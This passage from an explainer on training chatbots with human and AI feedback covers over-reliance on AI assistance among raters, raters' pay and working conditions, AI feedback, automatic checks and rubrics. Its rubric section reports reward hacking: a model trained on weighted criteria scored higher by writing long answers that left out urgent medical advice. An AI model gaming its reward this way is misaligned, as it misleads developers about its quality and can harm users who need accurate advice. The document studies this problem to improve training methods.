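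Other contractors had planted subtle bugs in the code. The reviewers found far fewer of these than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged the models, because the contractors who planted the bugs had generally kept those that a model sometimes missed.

The researchers gave three main reasons for the reviewers' results, starting with the most important: reviewers made fewer comments than the models, they often didn't know the software library involved, and some bugs were very difficult. A developer who recruits specialists therefore needs to match them closely to the task, since a general programming qualification may not cover the part of a program that is wrong.

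CriticGPT also helped people find mistakes that earlier raters had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, and people re-examined the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters re-examined "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out as suspicious.

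The critic also invented bugs, much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many real problems as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the improved ratings. They warned that critiques might introduce consistent new biases, which could do more harm in training than scattered human mistakes.

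### Help that raters trust too much

Whether AI help improves a rating depends on what the rater sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. Careful raters had already classified each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Workers from Prolific judged the sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, and taking a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was correct 87.7% of the time.

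The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, while the human majority was right on 71.3% of them. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Without help, individual raters in this round were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant gain. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker had reached the right verdict, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

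Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better still when it was right, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = a × gain when the AI is right − (1 − a) × loss when it is wrong

The share of items on which the AI is right, a, was about 0.6 for the uncertain sentences, so a 22-point loss on the wrong verdicts would cancel a 15-point gain on the right ones. If a were 0.88, as it was for the whole set, the same 15-point gain would raise average accuracy even if raters accepted every wrong verdict. A developer who checks only average accuracy can therefore miss that raters have stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

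When raters who saw quotations judged the uncertain sentences, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because these ratings came later than the unassisted ones used for comparison. In a third round, unaided raters reached 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% with their ratings. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the version with the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adjusting the help as raters improve.

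Other recent studies also found that people have trouble rejecting wrong suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. It rose by only 5.3 points when the model was wrong, which could have been chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

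AI assistance can help reviewers overall even when they accept some of its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the legal requirements for court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted. Combining people with AI also helped when researchers labelled comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Adding human curation to a language model's labels raised their agreement with the original human labels from 75% to 87% on objective questions and from 63% to 77% on subjective ones.

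An AI's mistakes seem to do less harm when it presents evidence without recommending one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes a test in which people reporting illegal online content had to choose the relevant legal provision. Some were given evidence for and against the options, which the paper calls "evaluative" help. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people given a conventional explanation.

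Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, applies the same idea, but results differ between studies. In Jain and colleagues' study, two opposing sets of arguments neither improved fact-checking nor caused over-reliance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports better results. Accuracy rose by up to 25 points in some groups of human judges who followed a debate, and fell by 2 to 3 points with a single AI adviser. None of these within-group changes remained significant after statistical correction.

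Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. Developers should therefore be wary of treating raters' confidence after a discussion as a sign that they are right.

The choice of rater also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. Those with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate overall because they corrected more of the AI's mistakes, although they also changed more correct labels.

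### A test with planted answers

A developer can measure the problem directly by giving raters answers of known quality:

1. Collect questions whose answers someone can establish without relying on the raters, for example with a full set of software tests or experts who have no time limit.
2. Have the current model answer them, and keep roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
3. Mix these into the raters' ordinary work, with the usual time limit, sources and AI help.
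4. Record how often raters approve the right answers and how often they approve the wrong ones.
5. Repeat the test with new questions and answers after each round of training.

Suppose raters approve 80 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones before training, and 82 right answers and 48 wrong ones afterwards. If the model is right 60% of the time in both rounds, its overall approval still rises from 60% to 68%. The 18-point rise in approval of wrong answers is the warning sign. With 100 wrong answers in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 13 points.

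If a project collects comparisons, the developer can pair a right answer with a wrong one and count how often raters choose the wrong one. Running the test both with and without AI assistance helps, as does reporting separately on the items the assistant got wrong.

The model's own mistakes make better test items than mistakes people insert. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe, on average, and harder for people to spot than the ones ChatGPT produced naturally. Old test items also lose their value, as Ziegler and colleagues found when their policy's writing changed during training. The answer key must come from a better method than the raters used, because an expert who has the same three minutes and lacks the same sources may approve the same wrong answers.

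## Pay, job security and mental health of raters

The company that hires a rater usually sets the pay, the contract, the kind of material the rater sees and the time limit for each task, such as three minutes to check a long answer. Companies publish little about these conditions, so outsiders depend on journalism, lawsuits, surveys by groups that campaign for workers, and brief remarks in research papers.

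Many of these accounts describe "data workers" in general, and comparing chatbots' answers is only one of their jobs. A 2023 TIME report covered workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, for less than $2 an hour. The labels were for a filter that detects toxic text. These workers did not compare answers, so the report is not evidence of what OpenAI paid the raters who did.

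*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) also describes work related to preference rating rather than preference rating itself. Koebler visited Nairobi in early 2026 and interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company and then worked a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental-health care and against strict secrecy agreements. Koebler reports that people who do this work often earn only a few dollars a day.

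### What raters earn

The pay stated in research papers varies widely. The Safe RLHF project in China reported paying $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. Bai and colleagues said Anthropic's raters earned significantly more than California's minimum wage. But those on MTurk earned a fee per task, so their hourly income depended on how fast they worked.

Pay figures for Google's raters in the United States come from workers and organisers. The Nation (2025) reported in May that generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor owned by Hitachi, started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract. According to The Nation, raters hired through staffing agencies received about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after the agencies took their cut.

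The most detailed figures are in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA). Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

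These percentages describe 160 volunteers and may not hold for US raters in general. TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questions on union members, then spread the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints had more reason to respond. The two groups told participants in the introduction that they wanted to support organisations building workers' power. Respondents also included content writers and others who may never compare answers.

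Specialists can earn far more. Recruiters' advertisements from October 2026 offered attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Workers | Hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF raters in China | $7.02–9.09 | Research paper |
| US data workers | $15 (median) | Survey of 160 volunteers |
| GlobalLogic generalists | From $16 | Journalism |
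| GlobalLogic super raters | $20 or more | Journalism |
| Community Alignment raters in five countries | $28–90 | Research paper |
| Attorneys | Up to $400 | Job advertisements |

Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates are at or above the minimum wage in every country where it operates. Whether a worker receives that much per hour depends on which hours are counted.

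### Counting the unpaid hours

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. More than half took unpaid tests to qualify for work. Training was unpaid for 56% of independent contractors, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

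The effect on hourly pay is simple to calculate:

effective pay = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Someone who works the survey's median hours at its median rate earns 29 × $15 = $435 a week. The unpaid hours below are illustrative, but the waiting times seem realistic based on the survey.

| Unpaid hours a week | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|
| None | $15.00 |
| 3 hours of waiting | $13.59 |
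| 8 hours of waiting | $11.76 |
| 8 hours of waiting, 4 of training and tests | $10.61 |

When raters earn close to the minimum wage, a small amount of unpaid work can bring their effective hourly pay below it. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum wage was $13.75. At 29 paid hours a week, about half an hour of unpaid work each week would have been enough.

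Some workers report much larger gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes estimates from freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Counting all unpaid work, a language worker in Portugal put the real rate at about $4 an hour, and a US worker put it below $5. A nominal rate of $15 would fall to $5 only if someone worked two unpaid hours for every paid one. These are individuals' rough estimates, and few workers seem to keep the records needed for better ones. Only 22 respondents to the union survey had ever calculated their effective pay, and 73% of those believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

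### Work that can stop overnight

A high rate offers little security if the project is cancelled. Katya, the former journalist in Dzieza's investigation, first saw Mercor in an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but closed the page because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply and did. The job required a background check and monitoring software. She found the work interesting and well paid, and said it felt like having a real job. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat, but the project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

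Katya received her next offer from Mercor on a Sunday evening. She accepted because she feared losing this job too. The introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

People with regular contracts also lose work suddenly. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025, according to The Nation. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss a target. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for supposedly violating community guidelines and got only what looked like a template reply from customer support. A friendly manager eventually restored the account, which led the worker to suspect that an automatic flag had been the only reason for the suspension.

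Many respondents nevertheless wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, especially if they had children to look after or a health problem that ruled out other work. About a third reported a disability. A Telus worker in Virginia said the job could be perfect if the company fixed some of its problems. Scale AI makes flexibility central to its defence, and a spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive". Flexibility may be a real benefit, but people who can't take other jobs also find it harder to refuse bad terms.

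### Disturbing and private material

Preference raters can't avoid harmful text entirely. Anthropic's raters deliberately provoked bad replies to help train a harmless model, and OpenAI screened its raters partly for their ability to recognise sensitive content. But most of the evidence of psychological harm concerns people who watch violent videos all day, which is a different job from judging a few bad replies among ordinary requests.

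In the union survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could decline such work or transfer to another project, but 11% said the employer would fire them if they didn't sign. Even workers who are allowed to decline can find it hard to do so. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and of animal torture said that without sensitive tasks there might be no work at all. GlobalLogic contractors said that for a period they could ask for a transfer, but doing so was frowned upon.

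Most respondents (62%) said their employer provided no mental-health support, while 22% had access to online therapy and 11% had paid "wellness time". Only 1% had a limit on the time they spent with sensitive material. When the organisers asked what would help, 63% chose paid wellness time and 35% chose the ability to opt out.

Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task whenever they choose, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. But in a lawsuit filed in January 2025, contractors alleged that they had to immerse themselves in traumatic scenarios without such support. The survey can't show which account is right because it has no separate figures for Scale's workers.

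Raters may also read intimate conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Published in September 2026, it draws on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts, and is one of the few recent accounts of preference rating inside a leading company. Contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. According to the guides, replies should be accurate, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train the model to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human.

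The dashboard hides usernames but sometimes shows a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which can include where they live. Some users had asked the chatbot to keep their messages private. OpenAI told Cox that a model first removes personal information from conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Its contractors have instructions to escalate personal information and potential safety concerns. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

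A conversation with someone in crisis could distress a rater even if it contains nothing graphic. How often this happens is unknown. Cox did not survey the contractors about their health, and neither the union survey nor the other reports measured how many preference raters develop psychological problems. Asia's experience in Kenya shows how severe the harm can be for someone who annotates explicit material all day, but it is a poor basis for estimating the risk to a ChatGPT reviewer.

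### Whether conditions change the ratings

Workers often say that bad conditions lead to bad data. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly their own accounts. An AI fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The union study did not compare the ratings of well-paid and badly paid workers, or of workers with more and less time.

Payment per task seems to have affected whose judgements Anthropic collected, since it was one reason MTurk workers supplied most of the select group's comparisons. This doesn't show that the faster workers' ratings were worse.

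Paying raters per comparison can reward them for hurrying, even if they make more mistakes. In an invented example, a company pays $1 per comparison. A rater who takes 5 minutes earns $12 an hour and is right 72% of the time, while one who takes 3 minutes earns $20 an hour and is right 65% of the time. If errors are independent, a majority of three careful raters is right 81% of the time, and the company would need seven hurried raters to reach 80%. It would then pay $7 instead of $3 for about the same accuracy. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a rater could then work too slowly, so the company still needs to check quality.

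Time limits can turn an hourly wage into something close to payment per task. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for time beyond the limit. At $14 an hour, five minutes pays $1.17, so someone who takes ten minutes earns $7 an hour. Of the survey respondents who had a standard time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers under a three-minute limit, but the researchers did not test a longer one.

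Some payment rules reward a particular answer. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. A worker near the end of that time has a strong reason to report a doubtful case as misbehaviour. A developer who trusts those reports may train the model to avoid harmless behaviour.

Rules about expertise can have a similar effect. Google's raters used to skip specialised answers they couldn't judge, much as InstructGPT's raters skipped subjects they didn't know. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who judged only the prose could then give a good rating to a fluent answer with a technical mistake. In the survey, only 13% of respondents said they never received tasks they lacked adequate training for.

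Raters who aren't told what a project is for have to guess what a good answer should do. Katya's second project, for example, involved chats with people who seemed to be practising their English. If the product is a language tutor, a helpful reply might correct every mistake, but in an ordinary chat this could be annoying. Two careful raters who make different guesses will disagree, and the reward model will learn a mixture of the two standards. Secrecy therefore probably harms ratings of tone and style, where the right answer depends on the audience, more than ratings of arithmetic.

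Fear of dismissal can make ratings look better than they are. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers advised the worker to raise their average score by doing more tasks rather than wait for an appeal. A worker in this position may learn to enter the answer the reviewer expects.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and half of the second group start choosing A to protect their jobs. A now gets 80% of the votes. The expected agreement rate rises from 52% to 68%, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores more than triples, from 0.41 to 1.39. A buyer who looks only at agreement would conclude that the vendor's work had improved, even though no rater's preference has changed.

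A developer could measure several of these effects cheaply by randomly assigning raters to hourly pay or payment per task, or to a short or long time limit, and giving every group the same pairs with known answers. If judgements were independent, about 700 in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 72% to 65%. At $1 a judgement, this would cost $1,400. Because one person's judgements tend to share the same errors, a real test would need more judgements, ideally from many raters.

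### Monitoring

Vendors monitor raters partly to catch fraud, including the secret use of chatbots. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, which noyb says has more than 900,000 freelance workers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb alleges that Outlier violates European data-protection law by sending data about these workers to outside trackers and requiring invasive biometric checks.

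*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the complaints with Scale's policies. On monitored projects, Scale may capture an image of a worker's screen about once a minute, which can include private messages or other browser tabs. It normally deletes the images after seven days. Scale can suspend workers or withhold payment after an automatic detection, in severe cases after a single image. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

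Scale rejected the complaints. It said it discloses its practices, that workers switch on the screen recording themselves, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure accurate pay. The legal question is partly whether those purposes justify collecting this much data. For screen monitoring, Scale's notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests" rather than workers' consent, and European law requires the company to weigh those interests against workers' rights. As of early November, no regulator had established wrongdoing.

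Collecting such data also risks leaks. In April, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that contractors had sued Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data.

### Lawsuits over employment status

The main labour dispute over raters in the United States is whether they are employees or independent contractors. Minimum wage and overtime rules cover employees but not contractors.

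California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, filed a class action in December 2024 that relied on this test. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots, cut pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice. The second condition looks especially hard for a data vendor to meet, since rating and labelling are its business.

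Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases. The settlement, which a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved, covers people who worked for Scale or two associated companies while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees, so the case shows other vendors the financial risk but gives them no binding ruling on that question.

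A similar case against Mercor was at an earlier stage. A worker filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reported in June that Mercor had asked the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration. Contract terms can make it hard for workers to bring such claims as a group. The Dutch research organisation SOMO cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

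The US Department of Labor was investigating Scale AI, HireArt and Upwork for possible wage violations by August 2024, but later dropped the investigation. Gazetteer SF linked that decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work.

Workers have also won changes by organising. In 2023, with the union's help, Google's search raters got a rise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. The next year, Accenture staff who wrote Google help pages negotiated a contract with six weeks' severance pay, 30 days' notice of layoffs and a ban on keystroke monitoring. Those staff were not preference raters, but many of the terms would suit rating work. The secrecy agreements common in the industry make organising harder, because workers may not know what they can safely tell one another.

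### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains its main changes. If a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms will have to tell workers how automated systems judge them. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

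Workers will also have the right to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rights would have mattered more than a small pay rise to the Outlier worker who was suspended for three months without a proper explanation.

Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that only four of the 27 countries had met the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Germany and Denmark had not even published drafts.

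Most discussion of the directive concerns couriers and drivers, but noyb treats data annotation as platform work too. How much a rater gains will depend on national rules and on how closely the vendor controls the work. Vendors can already be penalized under existing law, so they can't safely wait for every country to act. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

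### What a buyer can require and verify

A developer that buys ratings can write conditions into the contract. Asking for records that would reveal a breach is better than asking for a promise of "fair pay", which is hard to check.

| Requirement | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Pay for waiting, training and tests | Logged and paid hours for each rater, with names removed |
| Enough time for accurate work | Task times from a pilot without a limit, and the share of tasks that run over |
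| Fair suspensions | The reason for each one, who decided, how long it lasted and whether an appeal succeeded |
| A real right to refuse disturbing material | The hours and pay of people who refused, before and after |
| Limits on exposure | Time each rater spent on sensitive tasks, and use of counselling in total |
| Monitoring that fits the risk | What the software records, who sees it and when the vendor deletes it |

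Average pay can look acceptable even when some raters earn very little. If nine raters receive $20 an hour in effective pay and one receives $6, the average is $18.60. The buyer should therefore also look at the lowest-paid tenth. The records should include subcontractors' staff, who at GlobalLogic earned much less than their colleagues.

Paying raters for some of the time they spend waiting need not make ratings much more expensive. If a vendor paid for three hours of waiting on top of 29 hours of work, its wage bill would rise by about 10%. If wages make up two-thirds of the vendor's price, roughly the share that Mercor pays out, the price would rise by about 7%.

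Fairwork, a research project, scores online work platforms on how they treat workers, which can help buyers choose a vendor. According to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour*, Fairwork's 2025 assessment covered 16 platforms. More than half offered no support for wellbeing, and only seven had policies on risks such as burnout or back pain. Eight platforms had made a total of 56 improvements since 2023 after working with Fairwork. A good score doesn't guarantee good conditions on every project, since clients can impose their own deadlines and rules.

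The buyer should therefore also hear from raters directly. It could run an anonymous survey that the vendor can't see and compare the answers with the vendor's records of hours and suspensions. The contract must let raters discuss their pay and conditions, even if the client's name and the model's outputs remain secret. The buyer also needs to explain the task's purpose in enough detail for raters to judge it, and give them a way to dispute a quality score without risking their next day's work.

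## When to use AI feedback, rubrics or automatic checks instead

Human ratings were already expensive, and paying raters properly adds to the cost. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a later chapter of the same textbook, that in 2026 one human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Developers can replace direct human ratings in three main ways: a model can compare the answers, a program can check the result, or a model can score each answer against written criteria.

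### AI feedback

Anthropic developed AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace those of raters, partly to fix a fault in its own chatbot. Its raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and changing that would have meant collecting new ratings. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, instead wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them:

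1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model criticises its answer and rewrites it, following a principle drawn at random. The new answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. After several such rounds, the researchers fine-tune a model on the final answers.
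4. This model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, and run reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human ratings of harm. Some of its advantage may come from clearer aims rather than a better judge, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. People still supplied the provocative prompts, the helpfulness ratings and the principles, which the researchers acknowledged choosing in a fairly ad hoc way.

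Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 using either human labels on pairs of answers or a larger PaLM 2 model's labels on the same pairs. Human evaluators preferred the AI-label model's summaries to the human-label model's 50% of the time, and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so neither model had a clear advantage. On harmful prompts, 88% of the AI-label model's replies were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label model's. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

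The AI labeller favoured answers in certain positions, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. If it gave an answer an 80% chance of being better when shown first and 50% when shown second, the training label was 65%. The AI-labelled data still relied on some human ratings, because the researchers used 3,000 to 4,000 human judgements per task to find the instructions that made the labeller agree most with people.

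AI feedback has become the default, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7*. The 2025 research he cites suggests sending the hardest comparisons to people and most of the others to a model. If each comparison costs $5 for a person and $0.01 for a model, sending a tenth of 100,000 comparisons to people and the rest to a model would cost $50,900, while sending them all to people would cost $500,000. But no study has established the best balance across all kinds of task.

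### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's output. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. The program assigns the reward directly, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so this method needs no reward model.

In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy attempts each problem several times. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

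advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the passes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so someone has to choose problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

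People also decide what automatic checks test, and a faulty program can get full reward if it only has to pass a few easy tests, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A pass or fail result doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than either alone.

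Even when a model really improves, the check may not be the cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards. A developer can test for this by repeating a short training run with random rewards.

Automatic checks can also create comparisons for tasks that a program can only partly check. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g". The developer generates one poem with that rule in the prompt and one without it, then labels the first as the better answer to the full request. A program can replace the rater for checking the letters, but not for judging whether the poem is good.

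### Rubrics

A rubric extends this approach to answers that no program can mark. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion. In their method, a strong model reads a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. An AI judge then marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

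In a second version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers tested several methods on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Basis for the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
| AI judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
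| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two results are close, which suggests that experts can contribute as much by writing a good reference answer as by writing the criteria. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the final answers, so the scores may partly reflect that model's mistakes.

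Another problem with adding up criteria is that an answer can make up for missing the most important one by meeting others. In the example below, a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The criteria and answers are invented, but the weights are those Gunjal and colleagues used.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care if the baby is under three months | 1.0 | Yes | No |
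| Asks the baby's age | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to use a fever medicine | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The long answer wins even though it omits the advice that could matter most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same problem in real training. A small Qwen model's score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly told people to seek emergency care. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

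Length alone did not explain the fall, since cutting the answers by 42% left the second score unchanged. Grouping the criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. In the fever example, if the first three criteria form one group and the last four another, the short answer still scores 0.62 and the long one drops to 0.38. The full method also cancelled a group's credit if the answer had a fault such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

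A developer can look for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, which is hardly distinguishable from the change of about 1 point caused by rewording an answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. Even when a strong judge was used during training, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including things, such as facts or disclaimers, and only 9% to being correct or leaving things out. The trained answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The link between the rubrics'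 weighting and these results is a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

Rubrics work well for some tasks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges working without a rubric preferred the model trained with rubrics in almost every writing comparison and in most dialogue comparisons. Adjusting the weights of rubric criteria during training can also help. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shifted weight from criteria that a model already met to those it still failed. This raised average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights.

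### How far to trust an AI judge

AI feedback and rubrics depend on a model's judgement. To interpret how often the model agrees with people, a developer has to compare it with how often people agree with each other. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students and six models judged the same 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. If judges picked each side equally often, they would agree by chance at most 50% of the time.

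| Judges | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78% | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 83% | 74–90% |
| Two models | 93% | 90–96% |

The models agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. Assuming independent mistakes, the same rough calculation as for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries suggests that people were right about 88% of the time and models about 94%. If the models' mistakes were also independent of each other, the models would agree with each other only about 88% of the time. They agreed 93% of the time, which suggests that they share some mistakes, so a vote among several models adds less information than it appears to.

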